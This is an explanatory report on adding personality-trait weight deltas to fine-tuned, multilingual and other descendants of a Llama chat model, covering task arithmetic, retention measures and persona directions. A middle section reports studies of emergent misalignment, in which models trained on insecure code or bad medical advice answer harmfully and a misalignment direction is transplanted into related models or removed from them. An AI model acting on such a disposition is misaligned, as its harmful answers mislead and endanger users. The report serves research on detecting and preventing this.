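# Transferring personality and value deltas to fine-tuned and multilingual descendants of a language model

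## Weight deltas, descendants and how expression is scored

Training a language model to show a personality trait or a value changes the model's weights. The change is a set of numbers, called a trait delta, that anyone can save and add to the weights of a related model. This requires no further training, so a developer could in principle train one model to be patient or outgoing and then add the trait to its specialised and multilingual versions.

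Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, tried this with extraversion. They trained Meta's chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 short English dialogues written in the style of a highly extraverted speaker, which took about forty minutes on two graphics processors. They subtracted the original weights from the new ones and added the difference to a Korean model that another developer had fine-tuned from the same chat model and released. Then they gave it a Korean personality questionnaire. On a scale from 1 to 5, the Korean model scored 4.44 for extraversion with the delta and 3.15 without it, although nobody had trained that model on the extraverted dialogues.

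### Checkpoints and their descendants

A model's weights are the numbers it uses to predict the next word of a text. A checkpoint is one saved set of weights. The Korean checkpoint, *Llama-3.1-Korean-8B-Instruct*, which sh2orc shares on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, has four weight files totaling about 16 gigabytes, or two bytes for each of its roughly eight billion weights.

Pretraining produces the first useful checkpoint. Developers start with random weights and adjust them on a vast body of text until the model predicts that text well. Instruction tuning then trains the model on example requests and good replies, which turns it from a text predictor into an assistant. Domain tuning is the same sort of training on narrower material, such as medical questions or a fictional character's lines. Both are kinds of fine-tuning, and both use little data compared with pretraining. Continual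 pretraining returns to raw text in bulk, often in a new language or a technical field, and changes the weights much more than fine-tuning does.

*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) shows that continual pretraining can move a model's weights much further than fine-tuning does. In models with 13 billion weights, fine-tuning Meta's Llama 2 mostly shifted each weight by less than 0.002. Code Llama is Llama 2 after continual pretraining on 500 billion more tokens (words or pieces of words), largely of program code. The weights of a programming assistant fine-tuned from Code Llama usually differed from Code Llama's by less than 0.0002, but often differed from Llama 2's by more than 0.01.

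The family tree that matters most for trait deltas has Llama-3.1-8B at its root, a pretrained model with no instruction tuning. Its best-known child is the chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From that chat model Sun and colleagues grew ten trait models, a high and a low one for each of five traits. The chat model has other children too:

- a role-playing model, which Sun and colleagues tuned to speak as characters such as Beethoven;
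- the Korean model, and a Chinese one;
- a vision model, which joins the chat model's language weights to an image encoder.

The chat model is the source checkpoint, the one on which the deltas arose, and all of these models are its descendants. Sun and colleagues call it "pre-trained", but it had already gone through instruction tuning. If someone continued pretraining the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on Korean text, the result would be a sibling of the chat model rather than a descendant. Both would belong to the same lineage, meaning all the models that descend from one pretraining run.

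According to PromptLayer's *Llama-3.1-Korean-8B-Instruct*, the maker of the Korean model in the opening case fine-tuned the chat model on Korean datasets, including question-and-answer sets drawn from Wikipedia. The case therefore shows a delta transferring to a model tuned for another language, which is a weaker test than transferring it to a model trained on a large amount of raw text in a new language.

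### The arithmetic

Let $\theta$ stand for all the weights of a checkpoint, in a fixed order. The trait delta is

$$\phi = \theta_{\text{trait}} - \theta_{\text{source}}$$

and the edited receiving model is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{receiver}} + \beta\phi$$

where $\beta$ is the scaling coefficient, a single number that sets the dose. The addition runs entry by entry: whatever training did to a given weight in the source now happens, multiplied by $\beta$, to the weight in the same position in the receiver. If the receiver is the source itself and $\beta = 1$, the sum is simply the trait model again. For any other receiver the algebra promises nothing, and only a test can tell whether the trait appears.

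The method is task arithmetic, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) to add skills and remove unwanted behaviors. A task vector is the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, on toxic internet comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same magnitude left both figures unchanged, so the effect depended on the vector's direction. Adding vectors also worked, and image models given two task vectors at once kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two separately fine-tuned models.

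Most of those edits, though, applied the vectors to the same pretrained checkpoint they came from. Giving a trait to a descendant is harder, because further training has already changed the descendant's weights. The closest test in the 2022 work is a small experiment on T5, a Google text model. Ilharco and colleagues took T5 models that they had already fine-tuned for four classification tasks, tried adding vectors from 427 public checkpoints, and kept the best for each task. The average score rose only slightly, from 78.1 to 78.6. The method also requires models with the same architecture, and in all of their experiments the models shared a pretrained start.

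Sun and colleagues did not use the plain formula for the Korean model. They wrote it as the source plus a delta of its own, $\phi_{\text{Korean}} = \theta_{\text{Korean}} - \theta_{\text{source}}$, and mixed the two deltas at different strengths:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{source}} + 0.6\,\phi_{\text{Korean}} + 1.4\,\phi_{\text{trait}}$$

Multiplied out, this is 60% of the Korean weights and 40% of the source weights, plus 1.4 times the trait delta. It therefore moves the receiving model 40% of the way back to the checkpoint the delta came from, and adds the trait at more than its original strength. Either choice could make transfer look easier than it would be with the Korean model as released. The role-playing and vision models use the same coefficients, 0.6 and 1.4.

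Deltas added to the same model can interfere with each other, and Sun and colleagues borrowed two remedies. One is DaRE ("drop and rescale"), from Yu and colleagues, which sets a random share $p$ of a delta's entries to zero so that fewer entries from different deltas change the same weight. It then multiplies the remaining entries by $1/(1-p)$. For example, dropping half the entries would on average halve the delta's effect on each layer's output, and doubling the rest restores it. Yu and colleagues could often drop 90% of a fine-tuning delta with little loss. But when they measured the programming assistant's delta from Llama 2, which included the changes from continual pretraining, dropping just 10% of the entries reduced the assistant's score on a coding test from 63.41 to zero.

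TIES, introduced in *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023), merges deltas according to the size and sign of their entries. It first trims each delta to its largest entries, because the many small ones contribute little to their own task but dilute another delta's large entries when the two are averaged. For each weight, it then picks the sign with the larger total magnitude across the deltas and averages only the entries with that sign, so that opposite changes do not cancel out. The sign step has no effect on a single delta, so *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2024) skips it. The step does apply to the transfer recipe above, which always has two deltas, the receiver's own and the trait's.

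### Rating a trait from an interview

The traits come from the Big Five, a standard model of personality in psychology. In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prefer it to the Myers-Briggs types for its reliability and validity, and summarise how each trait shows in a person's language. Openness goes with intellectual and cultural vocabulary, conscientiousness with words about achievement, extraversion with social and cheerful words, agreeableness with warmth and writing about other people, and neuroticism with frequent negative emotion.

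Li and colleagues also made the dialogues on which Sun and colleagues trained. They fine-tuned a separate Llama model for each Big Five trait, using 846,304 Facebook posts whose writers had scores for those traits. They then used these models to steer another model's replies in 10,000 everyday social scenes, which produced 100,000 one-turn dialogues in matched pairs with a high and a low reply. To check the steering models, they used a classifier trained on the real posts, which recognised the intended trait level in about 80% of a sample of the posts the models generated. A "high extraversion" delta is therefore the weight change from training a model to reply in small talk the way extraverts write on Facebook. Tests in other settings are needed to show whether it changes the model's behaviour more broadly.

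The result is usually measured with the Big Five Inventory (BFI), a 44-item self-rating questionnaire. *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (2026) still describes it as widely used and cites its continuous scores as an advantage, since they can show shifts too small to change a type label. But language models are unreliable at filling in such questionnaires, so Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) devised an interview instead in *InCharacter*, originally to check whether role-playing models had their characters' personalities. According to the project page, the model answers open questions in prose during the interview phase. In the assessment phase, a second model either converts the answers into the questionnaire's options or rates them as an expert would.

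Sun and colleagues use the rating version. They tell the model to imagine that it is a real person and ask it the items as questions, such as whether it is outgoing and sociable. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then scores each reply for the trait from 1 (not at all) through 3 (neutral) to 5 (strongly). Ten human raters scored 400 of the same replies, and their scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.92, which is good evidence that GPT-4o scores the replies much as people do. The correlation doesn't show that a model's replies to such questions reveal a trait at all, and there are reasons to doubt that they do.

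### Retention

To compare one descendant with another takes a measure of how much of the trait got through. Retention is the change in score that a delta causes in the receiving model, divided by the change it causes in the source checkpoint:

$$R = \frac{s(\theta_{\text{receiver}} + \beta\phi) - s(\theta_{\text{receiver}})}{s(\theta_{\text{source}} + \alpha\phi) - s(\theta_{\text{source}})}$$

Here $s$ is the BFI score, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the scaling coefficients in the two models. Ilharco and colleagues used a simpler ratio, the merged model's accuracy divided by the specialist's. A ratio of raw personality scores would mislead because models have different baseline scores. Before any delta is applied, the source model scores 2.80 on extraversion and the Korean model scores 3.15.

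In an invented example, a delta raises the source's extraversion score from 2.5 to 4.5, a change of 2.0. The same delta, at the same coefficient of 1, raises a medical descendant's score from 3.0 to 4.2, a change of 1.2. Retention is 1.2 / 2.0, or 0.6.

Now suppose the experimenters raise the coefficient to 1.5 in the medical model only, and its score reaches 4.8. Retention becomes 0.9, even though the delta fits the medical model no better than before. A retention figure is therefore close to meaningless without its coefficients. This affects the published numbers, because Sun and colleagues' transfer scores come from a coefficient of 1.4, while the scores of their trait models correspond to a coefficient of 1. They found that ratings in the source model keep rising as the coefficient goes past 1, so dividing the transfer scores by the trait models' scores would probably overstate how well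 the trait transfers.

The limits of the scale also distort retention. The high-openness delta raised the source's score from 4.24 to 5.0, the maximum. Its true effect may have been larger, but the ratio counts only the measured gain of 0.76. A descendant that rose from 3.2 to 4.3 would then have a retention of about 1.45, which would suggest that the delta had a stronger effect on the descendant, when the descendant only had more room to rise. A descendant that starts at 4.6 can gain at most 0.4, so it will look resistant however well the delta works.

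When the source's score changes only slightly, small rating errors can distort retention, even in the middle of the scale. The low-neuroticism model scored 2.20 against the source's 2.57, a drop of only 0.37, so an error of 0.1 in the receiver's rating would change its retention by 0.27. For low agreeableness, where the source fell from 4.24 to 1.33, the same error would change it by about 0.03. High extraversion is one of the better traits for comparison because the source rose substantially, from 2.80 to 4.48, and stayed below the ceiling.

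### Two views of why the addition works

One view is that a delta activates a disposition that the source model and its descendants share. Pretraining on human writing has already taught the source model how outgoing people talk, and trait training only makes it more likely to talk that way. Descendants inherit this disposition, so the same delta makes them more likely to talk that way too. Sun and colleagues lean toward this view. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) cites comparisons of models before and after fine-tuning that found many internal features in common, which fits this view.

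The other view is that a delta fits only the weights it was learned on. A delta is a list of changes to weights at particular positions, so it works in a descendant only if the weights at those positions still do what they did in the source. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that reordering the hidden units in a layer, along with the weights that lead in and out of them, does not change what the network computes. Separately trained networks therefore have no common order, and adding or subtracting their weights mixes unrelated parts. Fine-tuning from a shared checkpoint preserves the order. If that is the whole explanation, a successful transfer is evidence that the descendant has not moved far from the source, but it is little evidence about personality.

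The Korean result does not favor either view. Fine-tuning probably left both the disposition and the positions largely intact, so under either view we would expect the delta to work. The two views differ on three questions.

Distance from the source checkpoint is one way to distinguish between two explanations for retention. If descendants share a disposition, retention should stay high after a good deal of further training, as long as that training does not overwrite the disposition. If retention depends instead on how well the delta fits the weights, it should fall as the weights move away from the source checkpoint, whatever the training was about, and continual pretraining should reduce it much more than fine-tuning.

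A disposition that doesn't depend on a particular language should appear about as strongly in Korean as in English. If a delta is only a set of fitted corrections, it may carry English habits of phrasing that mean little in Korean. A model that learned its Korean from large amounts of new text will also differ greatly from the source model.

The sharpest disagreement is over models of another size or family. The plain formula cannot be applied when two models have different numbers of weights. A transport method re-expresses a delta to suit a different model. If separately pretrained models each learn something like extraversion from human writing, such a method has a counterpart to target in the other model. But if a delta only corrects particular positions, the method would first have to work out which parts of the two models correspond, and training a new delta might well take less work.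 *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) is one recent attempt at transport. Researchers who work on personality have mostly avoided the problem by training again. Sun and colleagues made new deltas for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba, and *FATE-5* (2026) trains each of its trait-control methods separately on Llama, Gemma and OLMo models.

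## The view that a delta turns on a disposition its descendants share

Sun and colleagues used 10,000 short dialogues for extraversion. These could hardly teach a model how an outgoing person would answer every possible question, which is a good reason to think the model could already imitate one. If so, a trait delta can be simple, because it draws on an ability the receiving model already has. Further training on medicine or Korean is unlikely to remove that ability, so the delta should keep working in descendants.

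This view is right only if the source model represents the trait before trait training begins, the delta works through that representation, descendants keep the representation, and the delta can still act on it after a descendant's weights have changed. Much of the evidence concerns activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads and writes. Activations change with every word, while the weights stay fixed. They are good evidence about whether models represent traits, but weaker evidence about whether a delta can still act on the representation in a descendant.

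### What trait training did to the source model

Sun and colleagues trained each of their ten trait models on a separate set of 10,000 Big5-Chat dialogues. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the replies in its data, and made three passes through each set. They seem to have updated every weight, since they don't list a low-rank adapter in their settings, which would train only a small add-on to the weights. The table shows the source model's BFI scores with each delta added at a coefficient of 1, and with each delta subtracted.

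| Source model | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delta | 4.24 | 3.65 | 2.80 | 4.24 | 2.57 |
| High delta added | 5.0 | 4.89 | 4.48 | 4.69 | 4.38 |
| Low delta added | 2.06 | 2.02 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 2.20 |
| High delta subtracted | 2.28 | 2.76 | 1.35 | 2.60 | 1.30 |
| Low delta subtracted | 3.44 | 3.22 | 2.75 | 3.60 | 1.75 |

Adding the deltas shifted every trait in the intended direction, and the effect was gradual. When Sun and colleagues varied the coefficient from 0.1 to 2, its correlation with the trait score was above 0.9, and agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9. The models followed instructions about as well as before. These results fit the view that a delta turns up a disposition the model already has, although the effect of a delta that taught the model something new could also grow with its coefficient.

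Sun and colleagues gave the same text to two models and compared their hidden states, the activations that each layer passes to the next, using cosine similarity. This measure is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. On the personality questions, the source model and the trait models grew steadily less similar with depth, especially after layer 16. When a prompt told the source model to adopt a personality, its similarity to the model trained to have that personality stayed above 0.90 throughout. On grade-school maths problems, trait training made no clear difference to the hidden states.

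The comparison with the prompted model is the most useful one. A prompt changes no weights, so the source model could already reach any state a prompt puts it in. If trait training leads to nearly the same state, it has probably made an existing pattern more likely. But two related models reading the same question will have similar hidden states anyway, so the 0.90 matters only to the extent that it exceeds the similarity without the prompt. Sun and colleagues do not quantify the difference. The maths result is weaker evidence, since a delta that only adjusted the weights used in small talk would also leave maths unaffected.

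The prompts' effect on behavior is better evidence that the source model had already learned the traits. When Sun and colleagues used a prompt to set all five traits at once, the requested levels correlated with the resulting scores at 0.83 on average. The correlation was 0.58 when they added five deltas instead, or 0.65 with DaRE. They also tried finding and amplifying neurons whose activity goes with a trait, but this moved agreeableness only between 3.0 and 4.2, a much narrower range than the delta's. Either amplifying those neurons is a poor way to control the trait, or the delta does more than amplify what the model had already learned.

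Sun and colleagues describe the deltas inconsistently. In their abstract, they suggest that the deltas "encode generalizable representations of personality". In their analysis section, they conclude that the source model already has these representations and that the deltas highlight them "rather than fully encoding the traits themselves". A delta that encoded extraversion would bring it to any model that could use the new weights, but a delta that only highlights extraversion needs a receiving model that already represents it.

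The results for subtraction suggest that the deltas contain much more than the trait. Sun and colleagues write that subtracting a high-trait delta lowers the trait score and subtracting a low-trait delta raises it, but their scores support only the first claim. Subtracting the low-trait delta lowered the score for all five traits. Extraversion fell slightly, from 2.80 to 2.75, and neuroticism fell from 2.57 to 1.75. The replies included disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings", which suggests that training on the dialogues teaches a model to chat like a person as well as to be outgoing or shy, and that subtraction removes both.

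The deltas' similarity to each other points the same way. Sun and colleagues found cosine similarities above 0.3 across the ten. If a high and a low delta were opposite settings of one dial, their similarity would be −1. Suppose instead that the high delta is $c + t$ and the low delta is $c - t$, where $c$ is what all the dialogues teach, $t$ is the trait, and the two are at right angles. Then

$$\cos = \frac{\|c\|^2 - \|t\|^2}{\|c\|^2 + \|t\|^2}$$

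and a similarity of 0.3 means that $c$ accounts for 65% of each delta's squared length. This is only a simple model of the deltas, but if it is roughly right, most of an "extraversion delta" is about conversation in general.

### Persona directions before and after post-training

Researchers can look for a disposition more directly in the activations. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a way to do this for any trait that someone can define in words. The researchers have a model write some replies that show the trait and some that do not, record its activations, and subtract one average from the other:

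$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}$$

The result is a persona direction. To test it, they add it to the model's activations while the model writes, which is called steering, and check whether the trait appears. Adding the "evil" direction made a model talk about unethical acts. One of their two models was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the source checkpoint that Sun, Baek and Kim also used. But the traits were mainly evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, and none were from the Big Five.

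Anthropic also found that the more strongly a set of training data activated a persona direction, the more the model showed the corresponding trait after training on it. Steering against the direction afterwards reversed the change but somewhat reduced the model's general ability. Steering toward a bad trait during training left the model with less of it than it would otherwise have had. Anthropic's explanation is that the added direction already accounts for the trait in the data, so training doesn't have to change the weights to produce it. These results suggest that trait training and steering act on much the same thing inside a model.

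The disposition view also requires the representation to come from pretraining and to survive later training. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, tested this on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. They looked for directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor in 17 pretraining checkpoints. An untuned model does not follow instructions reliably, so they described a character and had the model continue the story. They kept only continuations that a second model rated as coherent and in character.

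Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have formed earlier, because the method needs a model that can already write coherent text. Evil reached its full steering effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humor had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Directions from the early checkpoints still steered the finished chat model when Moskvoretskii and colleagues added them to it, although those from later checkpoints generally worked better. Nearly all of pretraining and all of the chat training came between the early checkpoints and the chat model, so this is strong evidence that later training preserves something of the disposition.

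The early directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. That is far above chance, since two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to zero. But it also means that the directions changed a lot during pretraining, and the early versions still worked. The steering effects were modest. In one test on the base model, the evil direction raised the average evil rating from 1.5 to about 13 out of 100.

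OLMo-3's chat training had three stages, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues could also see when the traits became harder to bring out. Supervised fine-tuning reduced only the effect of the impolite direction. The evil and sycophantic directions weakened at the next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favor the better of two replies. The final stage, reinforcement learning, changed little. A descendant can evidently keep a disposition even when it becomes harder to bring out, so low retention would not prove that the disposition had gone.

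The pattern was less consistent in a second model, the multilingual Apertus-8B. Directions for impoliteness and sycophancy from early checkpoints mostly still worked on its chat version. But directions for evil from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect, even though this chat version was generally easier to steer than OLMo-3's. Whether a direction still works after chat training therefore seems to depend on the trait and the model.

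### Moving a persona direction between models

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) come closer to the case of a trait delta, because they took a direction from one fine-tuned model and put it into a related model. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behavior starts behaving badly in general. After training on 6,000 ordinary coding requests answered with insecure code, some versions of Qwen2.5-32B gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

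They computed the direction from the difference between activations on misaligned and aligned answers. In one transplant, they took it from a fine-tuned version of the chat model and added it to the raw base model. In the other, they took it from a fine-tuned version of the base model and added it to a chat model they had trained on secure code. Source and recipient shared only their pretraining, and neither recipient had been trained on the insecure code.

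The recipients answered eight open questions, and a second model judged whether each answer was coherent and misaligned. Averaged over three training runs, 2.83% of answers were misaligned with the transplanted direction, compared with about 1.1% when Drake and Eberstadt added a random direction of the same size. In their largest test, with 2,000 answers per condition, the base model gave 71 misaligned answers with the transplanted direction, 18 with a random one and 11 with none. The secure-code model gave 67, 1 and 3 in the same three conditions. A sentiment direction, unrelated to misalignment, had no such effect on the base model. The misaligned answers were spread over all eight questions.

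The researchers had computed the direction from answers to those same eight questions, so they also tested it on the base model with twenty new ones. With the direction, 6.3% of answers were misaligned, compared with 3.4% with a random direction and 3.8% with none. The effect is real but small. Drake and Eberstadt excluded a fourth training run because it produced only one misaligned answer, too few to compute a direction from. They report the exclusion, but it means that the average describes only runs in which the source model had clearly picked up the misalignment.

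Drake and Eberstadt also removed a direction from a model that depended on it. A version trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers about 21% of the time, and deleting its own direction from the activations roughly halved that rate. Deleting a random direction changed nothing, and deleting the insecure-code models' direction did not help either. The medical and insecure-code directions overlap only partly, with a cosine similarity of 0.27 after correcting for the general tendency of activations to bunch together. Most pairs among four kinds of harmful training data had corrected similarities of about 0.1 or less, and one pair fell from 0.57 to 0.04 after the correction. Uncorrected similarities can therefore look much more meaningful than they are, which is another reason for care with the 0.90 in Sun, Baek and Kim's comparison.

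One failure is especially awkward for the disposition view, because the model had the disposition and the direction came from a close relative. The insecure-code direction was taken from a fine-tuned version of the original chat model, but adding it to the original produced no misaligned answers in 800. The original did have the disposition, since a second direction that Drake and Eberstadt built inside it, following Anthropic's procedure, made 11.5% of its answers misaligned at the same strength. They suggest, but have not tested, that the insecure-code direction includes features of the fine-tuned model that don't correspond to misalignment in its parent.

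### Different deltas from the same data

The insecure-code experiments also show that training data alone don't determine what a delta contains. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same examples in two ways. Full fine-tuning can change every weight independently. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns a correction to each weight matrix, which in this case could use only 32 independent directions out of thousands. The chat model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time after LoRA and 0.3% of the time after full fine-tuning, which is about the rate for models trained on secure code.

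The weights differed in a matching way. The LoRA delta lined up with the misalignment direction 3.7 times as much as a random change of the same size would, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning. This did not hold for the direction that Drake and Eberstadt built by Anthropic's procedure, so the result may depend on how one computes the direction. Their explanation is that a low-rank correction has little room to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training strengthens a general tendency to misbehave instead, while full fine-tuning has room for the separate skill. Consistent with this, the share of misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64, though each rank had only one run.

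So two people could train on identical data, subtract the same source checkpoint and get deltas that carry different dispositions. If they added both deltas to a descendant and only one "transferred", the result would reflect the deltas more than the descendant. It is unclear how often this happens. One of five LoRA runs on the chat model showed no misalignment, and smaller Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion weights showed little misalignment at any rank.

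The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning may matter less for Big Five deltas. When Drake and Eberstadt trained on openly harmful medical advice, LoRA produced broad misalignment at a rate of 25% and full fine-tuning at 22%. The Big5-Chat replies also show their trait openly, since a reply meant to sound extraverted does sound extraverted, so full fine-tuning on them probably changes the disposition as well. But when the researchers cut the medical delta to its strongest components and then restored more of them, the misalignment came back gradually rather than all at once, which suggests that it was spread widely over the weight change.

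Steering along the direction during training did not create the disposition either. Drake and Eberstadt steered the model toward misalignment while they fully fine-tuned it on insecure code, then tested it without steering. The model gave misaligned answers 0.50% of the time, the same rate as when it was trained without steering, and training with a random direction gave 0.58%. Anthropic found that steering during training can make it unnecessary for the weights to change, which may help explain this result. A direction that produces a behavior when added to activations does not necessarily train the model to produce that behavior without it.

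### From activations back to weights

Persona directions support the disposition view of trait deltas only if changes to activations and changes to weights amount to much the same thing. In the simplest case they do. A layer that multiplies its input $h$ by a weight matrix $W$ gives, after a change to the weights,

$$(W + \Delta W)h = Wh + \Delta W h$$

so the delta shifts the layer's output by $\Delta W h$. Steering shifts the output by a fixed $v$. The two match when $\Delta W h$ is close to $v$ for every input that matters.

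Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, work this out for the layers in models such as Llama and Qwen. Part of each layer computes

$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_d\big(\phi(W_g h) \odot W_u h\big)$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Shifting the input by $\Delta h$ changes the inner terms by $W_g\Delta h$ and $W_u\Delta h$. Changing the weights changes them by $\Delta W_g h$ and $\Delta W_u h$ instead, and the two have the same effect on the output if these quantities agree. Changing $W_d$ adds a further term that no small shift to the input can be relied on to imitate, but a shift to the output can. All of this holds to first order, meaning for changes small enough that their squares hardly matter.

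In practice, activation shifts can come close to matching fine-tuning. Adila and colleagues trained shifts at the end of every layer and came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning on average across six reasoning and comprehension tasks; the ICML 2026 abstract of *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* gives the gap as 0.4% to 1.5%. Those shifts varied with the input. Single vectors, which are much more like persona directions, fell short by 1.7 to 4.7 points on average, depending on the model. Weight changes and shifts can also each express some functions that the other cannot. A layer adds its computed result to its input, and steering at the end of the layer acts on the sum, while a weight change can alter the computed result alone. The researchers call their equivalence "local and first-order" and warn that it may not hold for large changes.

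Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, went in the direction that matters most here, from weight deltas to activation directions. They ask how a layer's activations change as the scaling coefficient $\beta$ rises from zero:

$$h(x, \beta) = h(x) + \beta\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial \beta}(x, 0) + r(\beta), \qquad \|r(\beta)\| \le \tfrac{1}{2}K\beta^2$$

The middle term is the direction in which the delta first moves the activations on input $x$, and averaging it over many inputs gives one steering vector. The remainder $r$ is the part of the change that this linear term leaves out, and $K$ measures how sharply the activations curve as $\beta$ grows. The bound on $r$ scales with $\beta^2$, so for the same $K$ it is almost twice as large at $\beta = 1.4$, the coefficient in the Korean transfer, as at $\beta = 1$. Averaging adds a second error because the delta moves the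 activations differently on different inputs.

Kunda and colleagues tried this on three small models with deltas for three writing styles, alone and in combination. The styles were elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic, showy language. The steering vectors produced the intended style 42.6% of the time on average, and the weight deltas 78.2%. Part of this gap comes from the set-up, since they steered at one layer but added the deltas at all of them. The gap was widest for analogies, at 20% against 74%. A good analogy has to suit the question, so a fixed vector may be a poor substitute for the delta there. Directions computed from contrasting replies, as persona directions are, did worse than the steering vectors, at 27.4%. A persona direction may therefore miss some of what a delta does even in the source model.

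In a descendant the inference has another gap. Consider a delta that makes the simplest possible change to a weight matrix, $\Delta W = v k^\top$. It shifts the output by

$$\Delta W h = (k \cdot h)\,v$$

Here $v$ is the persona direction and $k$ is the pattern in the layer's input $h$ that triggers the push. Suppose $k \cdot h$ is about 1 in the source when someone asks about parties. Further training may leave $v$ equally effective but change the layer's input so that $k \cdot h$ is only 0.2. The delta then pushes the descendant toward extraversion a fifth as hard. Applying the delta with a coefficient of 5 would restore the push, but would also multiply the delta's other effects. If $k \cdot h$ dropped to zero, no coefficient would restore the push.

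OLMo-3's early directions show that $v$ can survive extensive training, but they provide no evidence about $k$. To check both, a researcher could add an extraversion direction to a descendant's activations and see whether the model becomes more outgoing, then add the trait delta and measure how far the activations move along that direction. Sun and colleagues compared hidden states only between the source model and its trait-trained copies. If steering worked in the Korean model but the delta barely moved its activations along that direction, the disposition would have survived but the delta would have had little effect on it.

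## The view that a delta fits only the weights it was learned on

According to the opposing view, which this report calls the fit view, a delta works only in models whose weights still do the jobs they did in the source model. An extraversion delta for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct consists of about eight billion small weight changes. Each change helped make the source model outgoing only because of what that weight did there.

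On this view, a personality delta should transfer to a descendant for the same reason as any other delta, and fail in the same cases. This puts a delta for extraversion on the same footing as one for writing code or for ending every reply with a question.

### A network small enough to work by hand

The problem already appears in a network with two hidden units. Both units use the function relu, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Model A takes a number $x$ and computes

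$$f_A(x) = 2\,\mathrm{relu}(x) + 1\,\mathrm{relu}(-x)$$

so its output weights are (2, 1). Model B has the same two units in the opposite order and output weights (1, 2), and it gives the same output as A for every $x$. Now suppose someone fine-tunes A to give larger outputs for positive numbers, and the resulting delta adds 1 to the first output weight.

| Model | Output weights | Output at $x=3$ | Output at $x=-3$ |
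|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 6 | 3 |
| A with delta (+1, 0) | (3, 1) | 9 | 3 |
| B | (1, 2) | 6 | 3 |
| B with delta (+1, 0) | (2, 2) | 6 | 6 |
| B with reordered delta (0, +1) | (1, 3) | 9 | 3 |

In B, the first output weight belongs to $\mathrm{relu}(-x)$, so the delta does not change the output for positive inputs and doubles it at −3. A larger scaling coefficient would only make the wrong output larger. Reordering the delta to match B's units fully corrects the error.

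Even when the hidden units are in the right order, a delta can have an effect of the wrong size. Suppose a model computes $\mathrm{relu}(2x)$ in its first unit and gives it an output weight of 1 instead of 2. The model matches A on every input, but the original delta raises its output at $x = 3$ from 6 to 12.

### Orderings, scales and rotations

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, give the general rule for reordering. Let $W_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ be the weights and biases of layer $\ell$, and let $P$ be a matrix that reorders the layer's units. Then

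$$W'_\ell = PW_\ell, \qquad b'_\ell = Pb_\ell, \qquad W'_{\ell+1} = W_{\ell+1}P^\top$$

gives a network with different weights and exactly the same behavior. A delta needs the same treatment. If $P_{\ell-1}$ and $P_\ell$ reorder two neighboring layers, the part of the delta that belongs to $W_\ell$ becomes $P_\ell\,\phi_\ell\,P_{\ell-1}^\top$, which is the toy repair written for any network. By the researchers' count, a network with three layers of 512 units has about $10^{3498}$ equivalent orderings. Chance settles which one a training run arrives at.

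To see how well two networks' weights fit together, researchers move in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and track the loss $L$, the error that training tries to reduce. The loss barrier is the worst point on the way, compared with the average of the two ends:

$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le1} L\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A + \lambda\theta_B\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(\theta_A) + L(\theta_B)\big)$$

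Two networks are linearly mode connected if this barrier is about zero. The toy models compute the same function but are not linearly mode connected. A's units multiply $x$ by 1 and −1 before applying relu, and B's multiply it by −1 and 1. Averaging the two models' weights makes both multipliers zero, so the blended model outputs 0 for every input.

Ainsworth and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers from different random weights and found that blending them directly made performance much worse. When they first reordered one network to match the other, the drop in performance disappeared for handwritten digits and for wide networks trained on a set of small photographs. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, the drop shrank by 67%. Blending still made narrow networks perform worse, so either the search missed the right ordering or the networks also differed in some other way.

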